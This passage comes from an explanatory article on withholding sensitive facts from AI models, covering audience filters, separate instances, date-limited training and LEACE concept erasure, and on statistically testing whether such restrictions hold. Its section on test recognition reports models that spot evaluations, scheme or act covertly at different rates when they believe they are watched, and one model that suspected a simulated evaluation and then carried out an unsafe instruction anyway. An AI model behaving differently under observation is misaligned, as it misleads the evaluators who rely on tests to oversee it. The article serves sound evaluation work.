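Liu tested the design on 79 invented scenarios. The filter kept every forbidden fact out of the prompt and let every permitted fact in. Without it, forbidden facts entered the prompt in all 79 scenarios. As Liu acknowledges, the exclusion of forbidden facts follows from the rule, which is a fixed check on labels and doesn't depend on how a model behaves. The scenarios mainly test whether the software applies the rule correctly.

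The rule can also withhold too much. Even if the woman's sister and mother each learned of the diagnosis in separate conversations, the assistant can't use it when all three talk together. Some stored summaries combine facts from several conversations without recording where each came from, so the software withholds them from everyone except the owner.

The filter doesn't help when the woman asks the assistant to rank her job offers, because it selects facts by audience rather than by task. She is alone with the assistant, so her diagnosis enters the prompt. The same happens if she privately asks for a draft cover letter, even though an employer will read it. To cover these cases, the software would also have to identify the task and check whether each fact may be used for it before the model read anything. Liu didn't test this.

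### Giving the decision to a separate instance

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context window. One instance can handle the sensitive facts while a fresh one makes the decision. For the delivery planner, the first instance would read the whole application and pass on a version without the health information. The second would read only that version and decide whether to offer him a job.

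The second instance can learn about the illness only from what the first passes on. It is a true ignorant counterpart if it receives exactly what it would have received had the application never mentioned the illness. Christian and Mazor ensured this by removing race and gender from their cases themselves. A model that has read the cover letter may not produce a version unaffected by the illness. It might describe the ten-month gap at length and the test results briefly. If it has to rate the man's reliability from 1 to 5, it might give him a 2 because it predicts absences, and the second instance would then reject him based on a score that doesn't show the illness's influence.

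Even the choice between two neutral words can give a trait away. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job-matching profiles. They paired each profile with 40 names, half male and half female, so each model wrote 1,200 résumés. The researchers then deleted the names and personal details and neutralised gendered nouns, for example by changing "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater". A simple classifier based on word frequencies could still often tell whether the model had been given a male or a female name:

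| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender identified correctly | German or Turkish name identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The clearest clue to gender was "Fachkraft", a neutral term for a specialist, which all three models associated with female names. For men, GPT-4o mini favoured "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau", which the researchers had merged into a single form, and Gemini favoured "Profi". An employer could remove this clue by merging "Fachkraft" with the other terms, but would first have to discover it.

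Leininger and colleagues point out that being able to recover gender from résumés isn't evidence of discrimination. Their classifier learned from résumés labelled by gender, and they didn't test whether a hiring model would respond to the same words. The near-chance results for ethnicity are based only on single words, so a classifier that examined whole phrases might do better.

Limiting what passes between the instances reduces the risk. Ordinary software could copy the test results and employment dates word for word, and the first instance would fill in only a few fixed fields. Ten yes-or-no fields allow only 1,024 different messages, far fewer than a page of prose allows. But even one field can reveal an illness if the illness determines the answer, so the fields should contain facts that someone can check, such as whether the man has a driving licence, rather than judgements, such as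 whether he seems reliable.

The second instance's decision should also be final, because a model that knows the restricted fact may overrule it. GPT-4.1 sometimes did this in the disputes Christian and Mazor used.

### Training a model only on text up to a date

Neither method can withhold what a model learned in training. A model told to ignore later events still keeps much of the advantage of knowing about them, so some researchers instead train models on text that ends before those events.

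Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve small models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, produced a larger series covering the same years. Other models have much earlier cutoffs. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918.

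The table shows how some of them do on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short description. Guessing would score 25%. The scores come from two papers, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 49.8% |
| DatedGPT | 2024 | 1.3 billion | 53.2% |
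| Kelly and colleagues' largest model | 2024 | 4 billion | 72.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B, with no date filter | – | 4 billion | 76.0% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that a date limit reduces performance "very little", which is too generous to their model. It averaged 58.1% across seven tests, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B and 58.5% for a Gemma model a quarter of its size. But they are probably right that the gap comes more from the scale of training than from the date limit. The DatedGPT models scored about as well as older unrestricted models of similar size, and the one with a 2013 cutoff did almost as well as the one with a 2024 cutoff.

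For earlier cutoffs, the text is a bigger problem. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design, trained with the same amount of computation on modern web pages. Talkie did worse on average, and removing questions that a model with a 1930 cutoff couldn't be expected to answer only halved the gap. They suspect poor scans explain part of the remaining gap. In their experiments, models trained on uncorrected machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

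Keeping later information out of the training data also depends on every document having the right date. Talkie contains some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. TypewriterLM leaked the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both of TypewriterLM's leaks to publications that the library had catalogued under the year the series began, so the filter let later volumes through. In one test, the leakiest version of TypewriterLM recalled only 0.6% of events after the cutoff date, but it also recalled only 20.3% of earlier ones, so the low figure for later events partly reflects poor recall in general.

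Modern models know far more about the past, and some are good at keeping to a date. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie scored 22.6 for knowledge and 87.7 for fidelity to a date, while the modern Kimi K3 scored 94.4 and 94.8. The modern model may therefore be the better choice for writing in the style of 1930. But for a backtest, even a weak date-limited model has the advantage that its forecasts can't draw on the outcomes, if the dates are right.

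Yan and colleagues also used the DatedGPT models to measure how much knowing the future improves predictions of stock returns. The models rated about 61,000 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When each year's headlines went to a model trained only on earlier years, a rating one standard deviation higher corresponded to a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the difference was 0.330 percentage points, about a sixth more.

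Limiting training data by date can't exclude facts that appear in text from every period, so no cutoff would give the woman a model that understands job offers but was trained on no text about illness.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

A developer with access to a model's activations can try to remove a concept while the model is running. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method, named after the initials of "least-squares concept erasure", that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It has four steps:

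1. Collect activations from examples labelled for the concept, such as biographies of men and women.
2. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.
3. Find the direction in which they correlate with the concept, and remove that part.
4. Reverse the rescaling.

As a formula,

$$x' = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

where *x* is an activation, *μ* is the average activation, *W* does the rescaling, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling.

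After the edit, both groups have the same average activation. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds the results, so its average score is now the same for both groups. The paper proves that a linear classifier trained in any of the usual ways then can't do better than one that gives everyone the same answer, and that no smaller edit of this kind would be enough.

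LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose one number in the activations is 0 for every healthy applicant, 2 for half of the ill applicants, and −2 for the other half. The average is 0 in both groups, so LEACE leaves the number unchanged. But a rule that flags anything other than 0 would find every ill applicant. A language model can apply nonlinear rules, so erasing a concept with LEACE doesn't guarantee that the model will disregard it.

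*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind in models that process images. The paper measured how often a classifier rated a random photo with some facial attribute as more likely to have it than a random photo without it. Guessing would score 50%. After LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 50% on the photos used to calculate the edit and 54% to 55% on new ones. A small neural network, which can learn nonlinear rules, scored 86% to 90% on the new photos.

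The researchers also tried to hide whether patients had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment, while still letting doctors detect a collapsed lung from activations computed from X-rays. The two are closely linked, since 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. By the same ranking measure, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's success at detecting collapsed lungs from 91% to 73%. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube 77% of the time, down from 87%. The researchers then removed only the linear traces of the tube that remained among patients with the same diagnosis. Detection of collapsed lungs recovered to 86.5%, and the attacker did no better than before.

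Erasure has a similar weakness when a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies. In the original LEACE experiments, the rate at which the classifier recognised a profession typically differed by 19.8 percentage points between women and men. Erasing gender reduced the difference to 8.4 points and lowered overall accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the difference rose to 15.8 points, only a fifth below its original size. This may be because LEACE makes the average activations of men and women equal overall, but not among nurses or surgeons separately.

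Karvonen and Marks used a related method, affine concept editing, on hiring models and nearly closed the gaps in interview rates. For employers, this is better evidence than a proof about classifiers because it comes from measured decisions, but it covers only the models and prompts they tested.

### When withholding is possible

The woman with multiple sclerosis can easily withhold her diagnosis by turning off the assistant's memory, starting a new conversation, and pasting in the four job offers and her criteria. A separate instance that knows her diagnosis could still warn her about the yellow fever vaccine.

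Withholding a fact is harder when one step of a task needs it and the next must not use it. Suppose the delivery planner has dialysis on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. The employer's system needs this information to arrange his interview, but should not use it when deciding whether to hire him. One instance can book the interview and another can assess his answers. If the second instance receives the scheduling messages, it may infer the dialysis from the three unavailable days, so the system has to withhold those messages too.

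Some tasks can't be divided this way because the output has to depend on the fact. An assistant can't ask a hotel for a fridge for a guest's insulin without using the fact that the guest needs one. The insurer that charges more for red cars can't correct its prices without knowing each driver's race.

Other facts can't be separated from what the user wants the model to consider. If the woman writes "I'm too tired for the travelling job", she gives both a preference and a clue to her illness. Deleting the sentence would remove a reason she wants the model to consider, so she has to keep it and tell the model not to infer anything about her health from it.

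## How to test whether a restriction holds

The delivery planner's employer has told its hiring model to decide as if his application contained no statement about his health. Surface compliance would look no different in the model's letters, so the employer has to run an experiment, which takes seven steps:

1. Write down the rule, the decision it covers and the largest remaining effect that would be acceptable.
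2. Prepare three versions of each application: one with no health statement, one with a health statement, and one with the same statement plus the instruction to disregard it.
3. Have the model decide each version in a fresh conversation, with the same settings.
4. Compare the first two versions, to confirm that the health statement changes decisions when nothing forbids its use.
5. Compare the first version with the third, looking for a difference in either direction, since overcorrection is a failure too.
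6. Repeat the test with prompts, wordings and clues like those in actual use.
7. Check that the model still uses health information where the rule allows it.

Experimenters call these three versions arms, and we can name them absent, uninstructed and instructed. The absent arm shows what a model without the information decides.

A fourth arm, with the instruction but no health statement, takes little extra work and is often worth adding. An instruction can shift decisions by itself, as when Christian and Mazor's instructions made GPT-4.1 answer "yes" more often in general. The fourth arm shows whether the health statement or the instruction caused a change.

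For facts in the model's weights, the closest substitute for a control condition without them is a model whose training ended earlier. Li and colleagues compared two forecasting models in this way.

### Is there anything to remove?

Step 4 is a positive control, a check that the test can detect the effect it is meant to measure. Sandberg and colleagues' jury study failed this check, so it couldn't show whether the judge's instruction worked.

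If a test finds no effect, the model may not be penalizing applicants for illness, or the applications may have been too easy, with every candidate clearly good or clearly bad. Karvonen and Marks found that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone under their usual rule for selective hiring, so race or gender could affect few decisions. They raised the number of interviews on offer from 10 to 20, and the model then accepted 39% of candidates. An employer can similarly use a pilot run to find applications near the cutoff.

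If there is still no effect, the employer should report that it found nothing for the instruction to remove. This result may reflect well on the model, but it is not evidence that the instruction works.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the employer tests 200 applications in each arm, using different applicants. The model invites 100 people in the absent arm and 90 in the instructed arm. The difference of 5 percentage points isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.32). But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 15 points fewer invitations in the instructed arm to 5 points more. The rule may be working, or the illness may still be keeping many applicants from getting an interview.

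An employer that treats "not significant" as a pass has a reason to run a small test, since a smaller test is less likely to find a difference. Researchers also often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim only on a non-significant result.

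In an equivalence test, the employer starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is too big to accept, and checks whether the data rule that out. The employer first chooses a margin, say 3 points in either direction. It then runs two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the instructed arm is at least 3 points higher and one against the possibility that it is at least 3 points lower. If it rejects both at the 5% level, it can conclude that any remaining effect is smaller than the margin.

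A quicker way to get the same answer is to pass the restriction if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

Combining this with an ordinary significance test gives four possible results:

| 90% interval for instructed minus absent | Significant difference? | Within 3 points? | Conclusion |
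|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to +1.9 | No | Yes | The restriction holds within the margin |
| −2.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes | Some influence remains, but less than the margin |
| −6.0 to −2.0 | Yes | Not shown | Influence remains and may exceed the margin |
| −7.0 to +2.0 | No | Not shown | Inconclusive |

Results like the one in the second row are common in large tests, though they look odd. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares how well models solve puzzles in English and Korean, reports significant differences of up to 4.8 points for four models, all well within its 10-point margin. Some researchers would judge the third row more strictly. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control that also uses a 3-point margin, counts a result as a difference only if the whole interval lies outside the margin. Under that rule, the third row would be inconclusive.

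### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on how the remaining influence would affect people. With a thousand ill applicants, 3 percentage points means up to 30 lost interviews. If the employer normally invites half of all applicants, each ill applicant's chance falls from 50% to 47%. If it invites only 10%, the chance falls from 10% to 7%, a loss of almost a third, so the margin should be tighter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes how drug regulators handle this by using a ratio. Regulators treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between them lies within 0.80 to 1.25.

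Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. That is reasonable in exploratory psychology, but it would be a bad way to test a restriction, because an employer that tested fewer applications would get a more lenient standard. With 100 applications per arm and an invitation rate near 50%, the margin would be about 21 points.

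The employer also has to choose the margin before it sees the results, or it could simply pick one that its interval happens to fit. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' activations, labels its analysis with a 7-point margin exploratory because a reviewer suggested that margin after the main results were in. Alternatively, the employer can report the tightest margin that the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. Readers who think 3 points is too generous can then apply their own standard.

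### How many decisions the test needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of cases needed. For yes-or-no decisions about different applicants in each arm, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{\delta^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the invitation rates in the two arms, and *δ* is the difference to detect. The two *z* values are 1.96 for a 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power. Near a 50% rate, the bracket is about 0.5, so detecting a 3-point difference takes

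$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}400$$

decisions in each arm. Halving the difference to 1.5 points would require four times as many.

Showing equivalence takes slightly more decisions, about 4,800 per arm, using the *z* values that Lakens gives for two one-sided tests (1.645 and 1.28). That assumes the instruction works perfectly. If 1 point of influence remains, the employer needs about 7,700 decisions per arm to have an 80% chance of showing that the influence is below 3 points.

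Matched pairs usually reduce these numbers. If the model decides the same application in every arm, the differences between applicants cancel out. What matters is then how often the two versions of an application receive different decisions, and that share replaces the 0.5 in the formula:

| Applications decided differently in the two arms | To detect a 3-point difference | To show equivalence within 3 points |
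|---|---|---|
| 50% (no benefit from matching) | 4,400 | 4,800 |
| 20% | 1,700 | 1,900 |
| 10% | 870 | 950 |

Asking about the same applicant repeatedly helps only up to a point. If the employer runs 100 applications 44 times each, it has 4,400 decisions but still only 100 applicants, who may not be typical. In Miller's example with 198 questions, answering each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, but by the same formula, no number of repeats would lower it below about 6.6. The analysis also has to treat related cases as a group. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, doing so tripled the margin of error.

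*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for matched comparisons, grouped cases and sample sizes, and Tomek and colleagues offer an online calculator for equivalence tests.

### What to vary

A rule that holds in a bare prompt can fail in the prompt an employer uses. Even Karvonen and Marks's more realistic prompts generally lacked a detailed job description. The test should therefore use the employer's real job advertisement, company text and number of interviews.

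The employer should test each wording of the rule separately, since an average over several wordings can hide one that fails. If it tries ten wordings and keeps the best, it needs to test that one again on new applications, because it may have scored highest by luck.

The test should include both explicit statements of the illness and clues to it. In one set of applications, the man could write that he has kidney disease. In another, he could write only that he has hospital appointments on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. The second set is better compared with applications from someone who attends a course on the same days, because deleting the sentence about appointments would also remove the fact that he is unavailable on three days, which the employer may consider.

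A long prompt might weaken the rule, as mental load might for jurors. The employer can test this by placing the rule among the dozens of other instructions and pages of documents that a working system contains.

A model could pass all of these tests by ignoring health everywhere. To catch this, the employer needs tasks in which the rule permits using the information, such as arranging time off for dialysis after an offer. The answers to these tasks should differ depending on whether the model knows about the illness. The employer can count how often the model uses the information correctly with and without the rule. Only a drop under the rule matters, so a one-sided test is enough. The tasks should also include a few cases in which the model is supposed to warn the applicant of a danger.

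### What each kind of evidence can miss

The decisions are the main evidence, but an evaluator can also look at the text, the reasoning and the activations:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | Open mentions of the illness | Any influence the model doesn't put into words |
| Stated reasoning | Cases where the model gives the illness as a reason | Decisions that change with the illness while the stated reasons look neutral |
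| Distribution of decisions | Influence by any route, and its size | Opposite effects that cancel out, and prompts nobody tested |
| Activations | Whether the model represents the illness at all | Whether that representation affects the decision |

Reading the text is cheap and finds the worst failures, but it misses much of what Fairoze and colleagues' trained judge could detect.

To find effects that cancel out, the employer can count how many individual decisions differ between the absent and instructed arms. Some will differ by chance, because models' answers are partly random. Running the absent arm twice and comparing the two sets of decisions shows how many.

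A model's activations might eventually give early warning that a restriction will fail. Karvonen and Marks did an exploratory analysis of models that seemed unbiased with simple prompts. Models in which more race- or gender-related internal features influenced the decision tended to show more bias with realistic prompts. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

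### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in normal use. A model that recognises a test might follow the rule only during the test.

Current models can often tell a test from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify transcripts as one or the other. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. The benchmark does not measure how often models consider the question unprompted.

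Estimates of how often models recognise a test unprompted vary widely with the task. *SayDo* (2026) covers models that control robots. In hazardous tasks where the reasoning was visible, models wrote that they suspected a test in 19% of single-response episodes and 6% of those with step-by-step control. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such remarks were extremely rare in its tasks. Both papers' estimates are minimums, since a model may recognise a test without writing so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of problems in one coding test and 16% in another, but in under 1% of real conversations.

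It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. In another episode, a model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then carried out the instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments with similarly mixed results. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, but in another it had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models.

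*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the problem directly, by presenting the same task in a setting that looks like a test and in one that looks like ordinary use:

$$\text{evaluation differential} = \text{rate in test-like settings} - \text{rate in ordinary settings}$$

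In one example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If that rate is 20 points lower in tests than in ordinary use, the model schemes in 25% of ordinary use. Averaging the two rates would hide this difference, so evaluators have to report them separately. If they can't build a test that convincingly resembles ordinary use, they should limit their claim to the conditions they tested.

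An employer is better placed than most evaluators because it has real applications. It can take applications the model has just decided under the rule and run each one again with the health statement deleted. The first run was a real decision, so there was no test for the model to recognise, and the second prompt looks just like the first. This method isn't available before the system goes into use, when the employer has to rely on past applications and avoid prompts that look like an audit. Disguising the test can work well, as it did in Vohra and Ravikiran's comparisons between racial groups.

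### A sample report

In this invented report on the employer's rule, the employer expected the arms to disagree on up to 20% of applications, so it needed about 1,900 applications and used 2,000.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Rule | Decide as if the application contained no statement about health |
| Cases | 2,000 past applications, with and without a sentence disclosing kidney disease |
| Margin, chosen in advance | 3 points in either direction |
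| Invited, illness absent | 50.0% |
| Invited, illness present, no instruction | 38.0% |
| Invited, illness present, with instruction | 47.9% |
| Effect without the instruction | −12.0 points (90% interval −13.6 to −10.4) |
| **Residual influence** | **−2.1 points (90% interval −3.4 to −0.8)** |
| Share of the effect that remains | About 18% (roughly 7% to 28%) |
| Individual decisions changed | 12%, compared with 9% between two runs without the illness |
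| Residual influence when the prompt mentions a fairness audit | −0.4 points (90% interval −1.6 to +0.8) |
| Permitted use: arranging adjustments after an offer | Correct in 94.5% of 400 tasks, compared with 96.5% without the rule; the loss is at most 3.8 points, against a limit of 5 |
| Not tested | Other illnesses, indirect clues, other jobs, later versions of the model |
| Finding | The instruction removes most of the influence, but the restriction does not pass |

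The restriction fails because the interval for the residual influence extends past −3. An estimated 21 of every thousand applicants who disclose kidney disease lose an interview because of it.

If the employer had tested only prompts that mentioned an audit, the rule would have passed. The two estimates differ by 1.7 points, with a 90% interval of about −0.1 to +3.5, so the model may behave better when it recognises a test, but the data are inconclusive. Either way, the employer can delete the health statement before the model reads the application.
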